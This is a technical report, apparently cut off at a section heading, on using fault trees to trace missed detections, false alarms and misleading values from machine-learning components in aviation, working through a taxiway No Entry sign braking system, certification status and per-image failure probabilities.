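# Tracing False Readings from Machine-Learning Systems in Aviation with Fault Trees

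## False readings, learned components and fault trees

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding how an unwanted event can happen. An analyst writes the event at the top of a diagram and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it, stopping at causes simple enough to count or test. Aircraft engineers have used the method for decades, mostly on equipment that breaks. Machine-learning systems are harder to analyse this way because they can give false readings even when every part is in working order. Developers now use machine learning to detect other aircraft, recognise runway signs, estimate position and warn pilots when a landing will run too long.

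A camera films the view ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) searches each image for a No Entry sign, which marks a stretch of taxiway the aircraft may not enter. When the network detects the sign in enough of the recent images, a controller sends a warning to the cockpit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an emergency braking system of this kind. At its top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 20 more while braking. The network can detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, so it has little more than a second to do so. If it misses the sign while the camera and computer are working properly, no fault light comes on, and a crew busy with a chart could taxi past the sign.

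This is a *missed detection*, in which a working system fails to report something that is there. A warning of a No Entry sign on an open taxiway would have been a *false alarm*. A landing monitor that computes a stopping distance of 1,600 metres when the aircraft needs 1,900 has produced a *misleading value*, a wrong number presented as correct. All three are *false readings*, meaning wrong outputs that a system presents as valid. Silence counts as an output when there was something to report.

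The crew would also have heard nothing if the computer had crashed, but that is *loss of function*, where the system gives no output at all. An earlier safety assessment of the same braking system treated a missing alert as the loss of the alert. Pai corrected this, because an alert can fail to appear while the braking system and the cockpit warning system are both running. A self-test can detect a dead processor but not a working network that misses a sign.

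Designers sometimes deliberately turn false readings into loss of function. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) ran two differently built networks side by side and added a monitor that marks the output invalid whenever the networks disagree by more than a set tolerance. The crew then loses the sign display for a moment instead of seeing a wrong sign. The monitor can't detect an error when both networks make the same mistake.

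### How a learned component differs from written software

In ordinary avionics software, programmers write out what the program does with each kind of input. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military and Aerospace Electronics, explains that to certify such software, developers must connect its behaviour to documented requirements and test that it meets each one. A neural network instead learns to recognise a sign from labelled images that developers collect. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels well enough. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Bas Gouverneur, then chief executive of the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, explained that there are millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace how they affect the output. No line of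 code makes the network miss a sign at dusk, so a reviewer cannot find the cause by reading the code.

Pai describes this mathematically. A trained model is a function *f* from a space *X* of inputs (all the images the camera might deliver) to a space *Y* of outputs (sign or no sign). A true function *g* gives the right answer for every image, but usually nobody can write it down, so the developers train a model instead. A perfect model would have *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. Training uses only a sample of *X*, and outside the sample the two functions can differ. Where they do, the model has a *performance insufficiency*, which means that it gives a wrong output because it did not learn the case well enough, although nothing is broken.

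Developers limit the damage by declaring an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the component is meant to work, such as daylight, dry or wet pavement and a certain range of distances. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the training data. Such an input can still lie inside the declared domain, for example when a developer declares that a system works in snow but trains it on very few snowy images.

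Most aviation projects freeze the model when training ends, so it learns nothing further in flight. "Given the same input, it will always produce the same output," Gouverneur told AOPA. The standards body EUROCAE, in its description of WG-114, its working group on artificial intelligence, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Gouverneur is right about frozen models, which Pai defines as deterministic in the same sense. Determinism does not make the system always predictable, however, although the AOPA article concludes that it does. A deterministic model that misses the sign in a particular image will miss it every time it receives that image, but in practice no camera delivers exactly the same image twice. The angle shifts a little or a raindrop lands on the lens, and nobody can list in advance which of these variations will change the model's answer.

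Things can also go wrong outside the trained model. Software prepares the video before the network receives it, and other software determines how many detections justify a warning. A *learned component* is the trained model together with the hardware, pre-processing and post-processing it needs to work. If the model misses a sign in one image, the component may still confirm the sign from the other images.

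### The fault tree

A fault tree starts from a single *top event*, which needs careful wording. "Sign detector fails" would mix missed detections, false alarms and crashes, which have different causes. Gates connect each event to the events below it that can cause it. Under an OR gate, the event above happens if at least one of the events below happens. Under an AND gate, it happens only if all of them do. The branches end in *basic events*, the causes at which the analyst stops because there is data on them or because going deeper would change nothing.

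If the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not alter the chance of another, the arithmetic is short. For two events with probabilities *p* and *q*:

- AND gate: *p* × *q*
- OR gate: 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which equals *p* + *q* − *pq*

When the probabilities are small the product *pq* is negligible, and engineers simply add under an OR gate.

Here is a small tree with invented numbers. The top event is "the aircraft reaches a No Entry sign, the system indicates no fault, and the crew gets no warning". The system has two networks working on the images from one camera, and a detection by either is enough to raise the warning. (Dmitriev and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, requires agreement.)

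| Basic event | Probability per sign |
|---|---|
| A: network 1 misses a sign that the image shows | 0.01 |
| B: network 2 misses a sign that the image shows | 0.02 |
| C: dirt on the lens hides the sign without tripping the self-test | 0.0001 |
| D: a hardware fault drops the warning on its way to the cockpit, without a fault message | 0.00005 |

A and B sit under an AND gate, since both networks have to miss. The AND gate sits under an OR gate at the top, along with C and D, so the top event is (A AND B) OR C OR D.

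A *minimal cut set* is a smallest set of basic events that together suffice to cause the top event. This tree has three: {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The set {A, C} also causes the top event, but it is not minimal, because C is sufficient alone. Analysts look first for cut sets with a single member, since one fault is then enough to cause the top event. The dirty lens and the dropped warning are both single-member cut sets here, and adding a third network would not stop either from causing the top event.

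The AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Adding the probabilities of the three cut sets gives 0.0002 + 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00035, or about one missed warning in 2,900 signs. (The exact OR formula gives 0.00034997, a negligible difference.) The pair of networks accounts for 57 per cent of the total, the lens for 29 and the dropped warning for 14, so someone who can fund only one improvement can see which failure contributes most.

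This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and that assumption is most likely to be wrong for the two networks. Suppose low sun makes some signs hard for any network to read, so that network 2 misses half of the signs that network 1 misses. The probability of both A and B is then the probability of A times the probability of B *given* A, which is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. That is 25 times the earlier figure, and it raises the total to 0.00515. Low sun, which nothing in the drawn tree would have revealed, is a *common cause*, a single fault or condition that makes several supposedly independent parts fail at once.

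### From hazard to safety objective

Whether 0.00035 is good enough depends on what happens to the aircraft when the warning fails to come. Aviation engineers work that out before they allocate numbers to parts, starting with a functional hazard assessment. They go through each function of the aircraft and ask what happens if it is lost or malfunctions. Each such loss or malfunction, judged by its effect on the aircraft, crew and occupants, is called a *failure condition*.

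The effect of a failure condition determines its severity class. The class sets a *safety objective*, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the condition. It also sets a *development assurance level*, a grade from A (strictest) to E for how rigorously a function or item must be developed. Level E is for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. The scale below is the usual one for large transport aeroplanes. The rules for small aeroplanes allow higher probabilities in the more severe classes.

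| Severity | Typical effect | Safety objective, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, or passenger discomfort | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
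| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

The class depends on how the network is used, so the same network can fall into several classes. Dmitriev and colleagues considered their runway sign classifier in three roles. As an aid that displays signs to a pilot who is looking out anyway, it gets level D. As a monitor that raises a cockpit warning or applies the brakes when the aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance, it gets level C. In an aircraft that taxis itself, it would need level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft. Pai likewise treats the loss and the malfunction of the No Entry warning as minor, reasoning that the pilot's own lookout remains the main safeguard.

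The toy tree gives a probability per sign, but the objective is per flight hour, so the units need converting. With Pai's assumptions of two No Entry signs per flight and an average flight of four hours, 0.00035 per sign becomes 0.000175 per flight hour, well within the objective of one in a thousand. With the low sun included, the same parts give 0.00515 per sign, or about 0.0026 per flight hour, which is more than two and a half times the objective.

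Allocation comes last. In a preliminary system safety assessment, engineers divide the safety objective among the parts of the proposed design and use the fault tree to check that the shares don't exceed the total, as Pai does for the braking system. They also allocate assurance levels, and some architectures allow lower levels for the parts. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two dissimilar networks developed to level D, with a monitor over them, can make a level C system.

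Until now, only hardware has been given failure probabilities. Processors fail from wear or radiation at a measurable rate. Established software guidelines avoid failure probabilities because a programming error is either in the code or not, so software gets an assurance level and extensive review instead. Pai departs from this convention by giving the learned component both a level and a probability. Whether a deterministic model can have a failure probability needs a separate argument.

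### What is flying, and what is still waiting

The clearest approved case is Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System, which warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop within the runway. The system uses frozen multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, and has no authority over the controls. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for artificial intelligence in aircraft on 29 December 2025 while approving the system. A special condition is a set of requirements for a feature that existing rules do not cover.

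Donald (2026) reports in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved Embraer's overrun system for the E2 airliner in July 2026. The approval allows European operators to put the system into service, according to Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*. ANAC names no aircraft model and Donald mentions only "predictive algorithms", but it is fairly safe to infer that this is the same neural-network system, because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had already named overrun alerting as a likely first AI application for EASA, with traffic detection to follow.

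The traffic detector is probably PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American manufacturer Avidyne. It uses three cameras and a neural network to find objects such as other aircraft, birds and balloons, including traffic without a transponder, and alerts the pilot. Its developers are seeking level C approval from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) together.

Machine-learning avionics have been close to certification for years. *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (Thurber, 2022) gave 2023 as the expected year and reported that the application had gone to the FAA the previous December. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) later gave early 2025. In June 2025, *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (AIN, 2025), a promotional piece, gave the end of that year. Gouverneur gave the same target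 at that year's Paris Airshow, in an interview for *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), when the project had passed two of its four audits. *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* (CAPA) then reported a remark by EASA's AI programme manager that a traffic detection system, which the article does not name, might be certified early in 2026.

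No certificate for PilotEye has surfaced as of early December 2026, so it probably does not have one. Destinus (2026), a defence company that completed its purchase of Daedalean in January, described Daedalean's technology as "certified" in its announcement but did not name a product or a certificate. Destinus says that the civil work will continue and that the purchase will speed up military applications. It also moved Gouverneur to run military programmes, which is unlikely to have helped PilotEye's schedule.

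### Where the rules stand

Nobody has yet finished a general set of rules for certifying learned components. In the meantime, EASA has been using special conditions, including *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* for small aeroplanes, which draws on the agency's first concept paper. The concept papers are guidance, and EASA continues to revise them.

The agency sorts AI systems by their relation to the human user. Level 0 automates information with no link to decisions, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts alongside a person who oversees it, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) dates its first regulatory proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness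 and covers levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning is training on labelled examples, as with the sign detector.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would follow, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The agency released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with consultation open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI.

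Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee for it in 2019. Progress has also been slow here. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

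As presented in 2025, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning completed before the component enters service, and only up to level C. Applicants must still carry out the functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for level A or B. A sign detector that warns a pilot could qualify, but not if the same detector steers an aircraft with nobody at the controls.

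## Building the tree from the false reading down

To find out why a warning never came, an analyst must first write down what would have counted as a warning. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) requires each event statement to give both the fault and the conditions that make it a fault. For a system failure, the analyst first defines success, then defines failure as not achieving it.

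For the emergency braking system, success depends on how far from the sign the alert comes. Reaction and braking take about 66 metres at 30 knots, so an alert 40 metres before the sign is too late to help. A usable top event would be "the aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign at 30 knots, the braking system and the cockpit warning system are both running and indicate no fault, and the crew has had no alert by the time the sign is 66 metres away". NASA advises analysts to enlarge the box on the diagram rather than shorten a description to fit. Here, specifying that both systems are running and indicate no fault rules out a crashed computer, and specifying the distance makes a late alert count as a missing one.

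The definition of a misleading value also needs a tolerance, since every computed distance is slightly wrong. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, counts an output as a failure when its error exceeds a set threshold. The limit on that threshold comes from regulations if they give one, and otherwise from the tolerance of a comparable conventional system. Only if neither exists does the developer use engineering judgement, and the regulator must agree to the result.

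The analyst also sets the boundary of the analysis and assumes a state for everything at that boundary, for example that the power supply is working. NASA recommends showing these assumptions on the tree so that someone can reconsider them later.

### Small steps

The analyst starts at the top event and works down by asking for the immediate cause at each step. NASA's example is a tap that gives no water. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. A shutoff by the water company would be a more remote cause. If the tap works, the analyst asks the same question about the pipe, and then about the next valve upstream.

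Working down one step at a time is slow, but skipping steps leaves out causes. If the braking system gives no alert and the analyst writes "the network missed the sign" directly underneath, the tree has no place for the case where the network detected the sign but the message was lost on its way to the cockpit.

NASA's checklist sorts component faults into primary, secondary and command faults. A tank that bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld has a primary fault, since it was qualified for those conditions. If it bursts above its rated pressure, the fault is secondary. In a command fault, the component works properly but acts on a wrong signal or never gets the signal it needs. For example, a braking controller has a command fault if it issues no command because no detection reached it, and replacing the controller would not help. The checklist applies fairly well to learned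 components. A missed detection inside the operational design domain resembles a primary fault, and one outside it resembles a secondary fault.

NASA also has a "No Miracles" rule, under which the analyst assumes that a component works normally if doing so passes a fault along. For example, if the detector fails to request an alert, the analyst does not assume that a glitch in the controller will raise it anyway. If normal working would instead block the fault, the component must also fail for the fault to get through, so the tree needs an AND gate.

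How deep the tree should go is a matter of judgement. According to NASA, more trees have gone too deep than have stopped too early. A valve has over a hundred parts, and a tree that lists them all needs failure data that hardly exists. The problem is far worse for a neural network, which has millions of parameters. It is sensible to stop at a cause that somebody can test for or do something about, such as a shortage of training images of a certain kind. But the tree has to go deep enough to show anything that two branches share.

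### Through the braking system

The braking system is meant to keep an aircraft from entering a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway, or straying onto a road that crosses its path. Pai describes the system as a chain that starts with a forward-facing camera, which sends video to pre-processing software. The software turns the video into images of the kind the sign detector, a deep neural network, was trained on. The detector outputs yes or no for each image. Confirmation logic then confirms a sign if at least six of twelve outputs are yes, in any order.

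The confirmation goes to the emergency braking controller. The controller can send a signal to the brakes or an alert to the flight warning system, which announces it in the cockpit. Pai analyses only the alert. The learned component consists of the pre-processing, the detector and the confirmation logic.

This is a single-channel design, in which a fault in any element compromises the whole chain. Pai calls it the weakest arrangement for safety and reliability, but it does make the descent simple. Either an element received a good input and gave a bad output, or its input was already bad. For a missing alert, the analyst starts at the cockpit and works back:

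| Element | Good input, bad output | Bad input, so go to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Flight warning system | An alert message arrives, but the crew gets no warning | No alert message arrives |
| Braking controller | A confirmation arrives, but the controller sends no alert | No confirmation arrives |
| Confirmation logic | Six or more detections arrive, but the logic confirms nothing | Fewer than six detections arrive |
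| Sign detector | The images show the sign, but the network misses it in seven or more | The images do not show the sign properly |
| Pre-processing | The video shows the sign, but the prepared images do not | The video does not show the sign |
| Camera | The sign is in plain view, but the video does not show it | Something hides the sign, or the sign is not there |

Each row is an OR gate. The links between the elements need the same treatment, since a message can leave the controller and never arrive. The sign detector row also contains what NASA calls a combination gate, which triggers only when a set number of its inputs occur. Missing one image does not prevent the confirmation, but missing seven out of twelve does.

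Pai's own tree has fewer branches. A malfunctioning alert can come from the flight warning system's indication, from errors in its alerting logic, or from the braking controller. The controller can malfunction because of errors in its own logic or a wrong input from the learned component. Pai leaves the logic errors out of the drawn tree, following the recommended practice for conventional software, and combines the other hardware failures into one event.

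Pai also assumes that the camera works and stays calibrated, that no data is corrupted in transit, that pre-processing adds nothing unwanted, and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. These assumptions are reasonable for Pai's purpose, which is to divide a safety objective among the parts of a design. An investigator can't rely on them, because an alert has actually gone missing and the camera may have been at fault. The investigator has to check each assumption as a branch of the tree and put the software errors back into it.

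### Lost alerts, missing alerts and false alerts

The original assessment of the system came from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. By Pai's account, they listed two failure conditions for the alert: its loss without the crew knowing, and its malfunction. Under malfunction they recognised only the alert that comes when it shouldn't. A network that missed the sign therefore ended up under loss, as a failure of the braking controller to "track" signs. (The confirmation logic belonged to the controller in that version. Pai moves it into the learned component and drops the word "track", because the software only counts detections.)

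Pai's revision divides malfunction into two mutually exclusive states: a missing alert when the situation requires one, and an inadvertent alert when it does not. Loss of the alert remains a separate failure condition. It is easy to define the top event wrongly, and NASA remarks that analysts do so "a surprising number of times".

Pilots cannot tell a lost alert from a missing one, because they hear nothing in either case, but the two need different investigations. To explain a lost alert, an investigator looks for something that stopped working, such as a power supply, a processor or a cable. If the alert was actually missing, the self-tests will all pass, and the investigator will probably blame an intermittent fault that nobody can reproduce. The evidence for a missing alert is in the recorded images and the detector's outputs for them, which someone looking for a failed part has no reason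 to check.

The two failures also need different remedies. A second, identical computer helps if the first one fails, but it doesn't help with a missed sign, because an identical frozen network will miss the sign in the same images.

Both failure conditions in the braking system are minor, so merging them did not distort the safety objective, but it easily could in other systems. Dalla Corte analyses a system that advises helicopter pilots on lining up with a runway. In that system, a total loss of guidance is minor but misleading guidance is major, and the safety objective for hardware failures that cause misleading guidance is a hundred times stricter.

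Merging missing alerts with false ones causes another problem, because the two events need different gates. NASA compares two trees for a pipe with two valves in a row. If the unwanted event is "no flow", one blocked valve is enough to cause it, so the tree uses OR gates. If the unwanted event is "flow when there should be none", both valves have to let the water through, so the tree uses AND gates.

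The introductory example with two sign-reading networks works the other way round. Either network can raise the warning, so a missed detection requires both to fail, while a false alarm requires only one to fail. Adding a third network would make misses by the networks rarer but false alarms more common. The braking system's confirmation threshold involves the same trade-off. If developers lower it from six detections to five, the system will miss fewer signs, but a misleading reflection will need to cause only five false detections. An analyst who uses a single tree for "the alert was wrong" could recommend a fix for one problem that makes the other worse.

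Pai puts the missing alert and the false alert under one top event but develops only the missing alert. Pai concedes that the resulting requirements are too optimistic until the method also covers false detections. Anyone tracing a false alert from the braking system would first have to build the false-alert branch.

### A runway alignment system with three cameras

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) analyses, for the FAA, a hypothetical system with more at stake. After touchdown, the system steers the aircraft onto the centre line of the runway. One camera on the nose and one on each wing feed three separate perception units. In each unit, an input filter removes unsuitable images and a neural network computes the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its angle to the runway. The flight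 management system, a navigation computer, combines the results into a steering correction, which the autopilot carries out.

Paul and colleagues assign the system to level A, on the grounds that its failure could be catastrophic even with a pilot there to override it. They list failure conditions at three levels, which fall into two columns:

| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
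| Perception units taken together | Loss of correction data from all the units | Hazardously misleading correction data |
| Neural network | Out-of-distribution input: the filter removes the image, so the network produces nothing | Robustness failure: noise or distortion absent from the training data leads to a wrong correction |

Lost and wrong outputs are separate from top to bottom here, unlike in the 2024 braking tree. In the bottom row, out-of-distribution input belongs under "no output" only if the filter catches it. If the filter lets the image through, the network may well produce a wrong number. Dalla Corte lists two ways the helicopter system's input monitor can fail. It can block good data, which amounts to a loss of function, or admit bad data, which amounts to a misleading output. A full tree for the alignment system would therefore put out-of-distribution input in both columns,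 with an AND gate joining it to a filter failure in the "wrong output" column.

Paul and colleagues also count performance insufficiencies as failure conditions, even when the image is ordinary. They accept that no model avoids these insufficiencies entirely and that a developer might not call them failures of the model, but they include them because a wrong answer from one network can lead to wrong steering. This seems right, since a tree limited to broken parts would leave out the most characteristic fault of a learned component.

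The list is not yet a fault tree because it has levels but no gates, and Paul and colleagues point out that it isn't exhaustive. The most important gate is between a single network and the perception units taken together. A perception unit cannot detect that its own answer is wrong, so the design has three. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three sets of numbers disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

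That requirement does not cover two units that agree on a wrong position, or a large error that lasts only nine cycles. Two units could plausibly agree on a wrong position because all three cameras film the same runway in the same light, and the network that Paul and colleagues consider performs much worse at night. An analyst who draws an AND gate over the three units should put darkness under it as a common cause.

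### Below the sign detector

Pai's tree stops at the learned component's failure to confirm a sign. That is enough detail to allocate a safety objective, but not to identify what to fix. This report therefore extends the tree below, sorting the causes of a missed sign into design, training data and operational input, and adding the crew at the top. The extension is not part of Pai's tree or the 2024 assessment.

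- The aircraft passes the No Entry sign (AND)
  - The crew does not notice the sign unaided (OR)
    - H1: the crew is looking at something inside the cockpit
    - H2: low sun dazzles the crew
  - No alert makes the crew stop (OR)
    - H3: the alert comes in time, but the crew misunderstands or dismisses it
    - The alert is missing (OR)
      - A fault in another element of the chain, or in a link between elements
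      - The network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve images, although they show it (OR)
        - Design
          - D1: the developers chose an image size too coarse for a sign 85 metres away
          - D2: the network is too simple to tell the sign from similar shapes
        - Training data
          - T1: many training images carry the wrong label
          - U1: the sign stands against a low sun, a view that the training images hardly cover
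        - Operational input
          - O1: a technician has refitted the camera at the wrong angle
          - U1 again

U1 appears in the tree twice because it is both a gap in the training data and a difficult lighting condition for flight. It causes harm only when the sun is low and the network has not learned to cope with low sun. The same is largely true of rain on the lens or a faded sign, because an input is unusual only in comparison with what the network has already seen.

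Published analyses also differ on how to classify such events. Paul and colleagues describe a robustness failure as noise or distortion that the training data did not include. Pai attributes such fragile behaviour to an inadequate definition of the operational design domain and of the inputs to expect within it. That would make it a fault in the requirements, and so a design matter. In practice, classifying the event mostly means deciding who should deal with it.

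So the analyst records the event once, under one identifier, and repeats only the identifier wherever the event matters. NASA prescribes this for a human error that disables several components at once. In large trees, a triangle called a transfer symbol does a similar job for whole branches, by pointing to the place where the branch is drawn in full. An entry for U1 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
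|---|---|
| Identifier | U1 |
| Event | The sign stands against a low sun, and the training images hardly cover that view |
| Appears under | Training data, operational input |
| Test | Count the low-sun images in the training set, then run recorded low-sun approaches through the network |
| Possible fixes | Add such images and retrain, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain |

Listing the same event under two names would count its misses twice. Suppose the sun is low behind 2 signs in 100 and the network always misses those signs. The probability of U1 is then 0.02 per sign. If the tree listed the data team's "gap in the training set" and the operator's "awkward light" as two independent events under an OR gate, it would give about 0.04 for the same misses.

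### Adding the crew

The crew belongs above the alert in the tree because the alert only backs up the pilot's lookout. The No Miracles rule requires an AND gate here, since the aircraft passes the sign only if both the alert and the lookout fail.

Human errors also appear near the bottom of the tree, such as a mistake by the technician who refits the camera. NASA recommends explicitly including maintenance errors that leave equipment wrongly set up or affect more than one component. It also includes omissions, such as a failure to respond, but generally leaves out unprompted wrong actions, because nobody can list them all or estimate how likely they are. Leaving them out is a serious gap for false alerts, though it matters little for missing ones, because the harm from a false alert may come from what the crew does next, such as braking hard with another aircraft close behind.

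Low sun appears again in the crew branch because the glare that spoils the network's view can also dazzle the pilot. It is therefore a cause on both sides of the AND gate. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), which compares fault trees with another kind of causal diagram, identifies such shared causes as a difficulty for fault-tree calculations.

If we add the invented assumption that a low sun dazzles the crew one time in ten, H2 has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 per sign. An analyst who treats U1 and H2 as independent multiplies 0.02 by 0.002 and gets 0.00004, or one sign in 25,000. But the sun has to be low only once for both to happen, so the 0.02 should be counted only once. The correct figure is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one sign in 500, which is fifty times higher.

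To model this correctly, the analyst has to go one level below U1 and H2 and give the low sun its own identifier. U1 then becomes "low sun" together with "the training images hardly cover it", and H2 becomes "low sun" together with "the crew is dazzled". NASA's INHIBIT gate, under which a cause takes effect only if a stated condition also holds, suits such cases. This takes a little more drawing than the general advice on depth suggests, but without it the tree would show the pilot as an independent check in low sun, when the pilot is least able to be one.

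## Giving a learned component a failure probability

The fault tree for the braking system contains the event "the network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve images", but this event has no probability yet. For a processor or a cable, an engineer would look up the part's failure rate. A frozen network does not wear out, and it always gives the same answer for the same image. Conventional aviation practice implies that such a component has no failure probability, but Pai argues that it has one.

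### Where the randomness comes from

Software errors are *systematic*, meaning that a given input either always triggers the error or never does, so assigning them a failure rate seems to make no sense.

Pai accepts that a trained network is systematic in the same way. The randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which images the camera will deliver on the next flight, but some kinds of image are common and others are rare, and the network gets some of them wrong. Its failure probability is the share of operational inputs that it gets wrong:

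Pr(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) = Σ *I*(*x*) · *P*(*x*), summed over every input *x* in *X*

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's output, *y* is the correct output, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that the input *x* occurs in operation. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Suppose that, of the camera's images of a No Entry sign, 90 per cent are clear, 8 per cent are taken in rain and 2 per cent are taken against a low sun. If the network always misses the sign against a low sun and never misses it otherwise, its failure probability is 0.02, although nothing in the network is random.

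This argument applies equally to handwritten code, so determinism was never much of an obstacle to assigning a failure probability. A bug that appears only on 29 February, for example, also occurs with some frequency in operation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that testing conventional software against a statistical profile of its use is an established practice supported by industry standards.

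The more important difference is that developers can't correct a network's errors one image at a time. If a tester finds a bug in hand-written avionics software, a developer can correct the faulty line, so it would be odd to specify an acceptable rate of known bugs. Developers have to retrain a network, and afterwards it still makes errors, perhaps on different images. Since some errors will remain, it is worth knowing how often they occur, and Pai seems right to put that number in the tree.

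This probability needs more care than a cable's failure rate, because it depends on the conditions the network operates in as well as on the network itself. If the aircraft in the example moves to a northern airport for the winter, where the sun is low in 10 per cent of the images, the failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10 with no change to the network. Pai recognises this problem. The probability stays constant only while the mix of inputs does, so the operational design domain has to specify how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions the developer allows.

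The number is also an average, and a deterministic network can concentrate its errors in one place. Suppose a fleet encounters No Entry signs 50,000 times a day. Ten of those encounters are with the same sign at sunset, and the network misses only those ten. The fleet's miss rate is 2 in 10,000, which is the rate Pai's analysis allows, but every crew that passes that sign at sunset goes without a warning.

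Finally, nobody knows *P*(*x*) exactly. Pai proves that the failure probability equals the *generalisation error*, a model's average error on inputs in general, if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Developers can only estimate this error from a sample of test images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) objects that good results on a finite test set may reveal little about inputs outside it. Test results alone cannot readily show whether a network has learned to recognise the sign itself or something that happened to appear near it in every picture.

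### From the safety objective to a single image

Pai starts with the limit set by Dmitriev and colleagues, who allowed 4 failures to detect a sign in 10,000 flights. Halving this to account for an average of two signs in a four-hour flight gives 2 in 10,000, which Pai applies to each taxi operation in which the aircraft meets a sign. The safety objective is measured per flight hour, so the figure becomes 0.0002 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.0001. This is a tenth of what the rules allow for a minor failure condition, which leaves nine tenths for the other causes in the tree.

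Developers measure a network's performance image by image, so the limit per sign must be converted to a limit per image. The network has about 1.2 seconds to detect the sign. It processes twelve images in that time, and seven misses are enough to prevent a confirmation.

Pai then assumes that the network misses each image with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of misses then follows a *binomial distribution*, which also describes the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly *i* misses is:

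C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images are the misses. For seven misses there are 792 ways. The probability of failing to confirm the sign is the sum of these terms from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12. With *p* = 0.1, it comes to:

| Misses | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 0.0000502 |

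That is about 5 missed signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit of 2 in 10,000. The total reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. This leaves less margin than it seems to, because the total rises steeply with *p*. At *p* = 0.2, the system would miss about 39 signs in 10,000, nearly twenty times the limit.

The network misses the sign in one out of ten images, but voting over twelve images reduces this to about one missed sign in 20,000. This entire improvement depends on the assumption that the misses are independent.

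Dmitriev and colleagues had set looser requirements, with a miss rate of up to 0.19 and a threshold of five hits. They used the Poisson distribution, an approximation that works best for rare events, and Pai considers their justification weak. Their figures give about 4 missed signs in 10,000 in the binomial formula, twice Pai's limit.

Pai also limits the share of misses in a window of twelve images to the expected share plus one standard deviation, which is 18.7 per cent, or 2.2 images. This limit can't sensibly apply to every window. Even with independent misses, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images in 11 per cent of windows, and the system would still confirm nearly all of the signs in those windows.

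### How many test images

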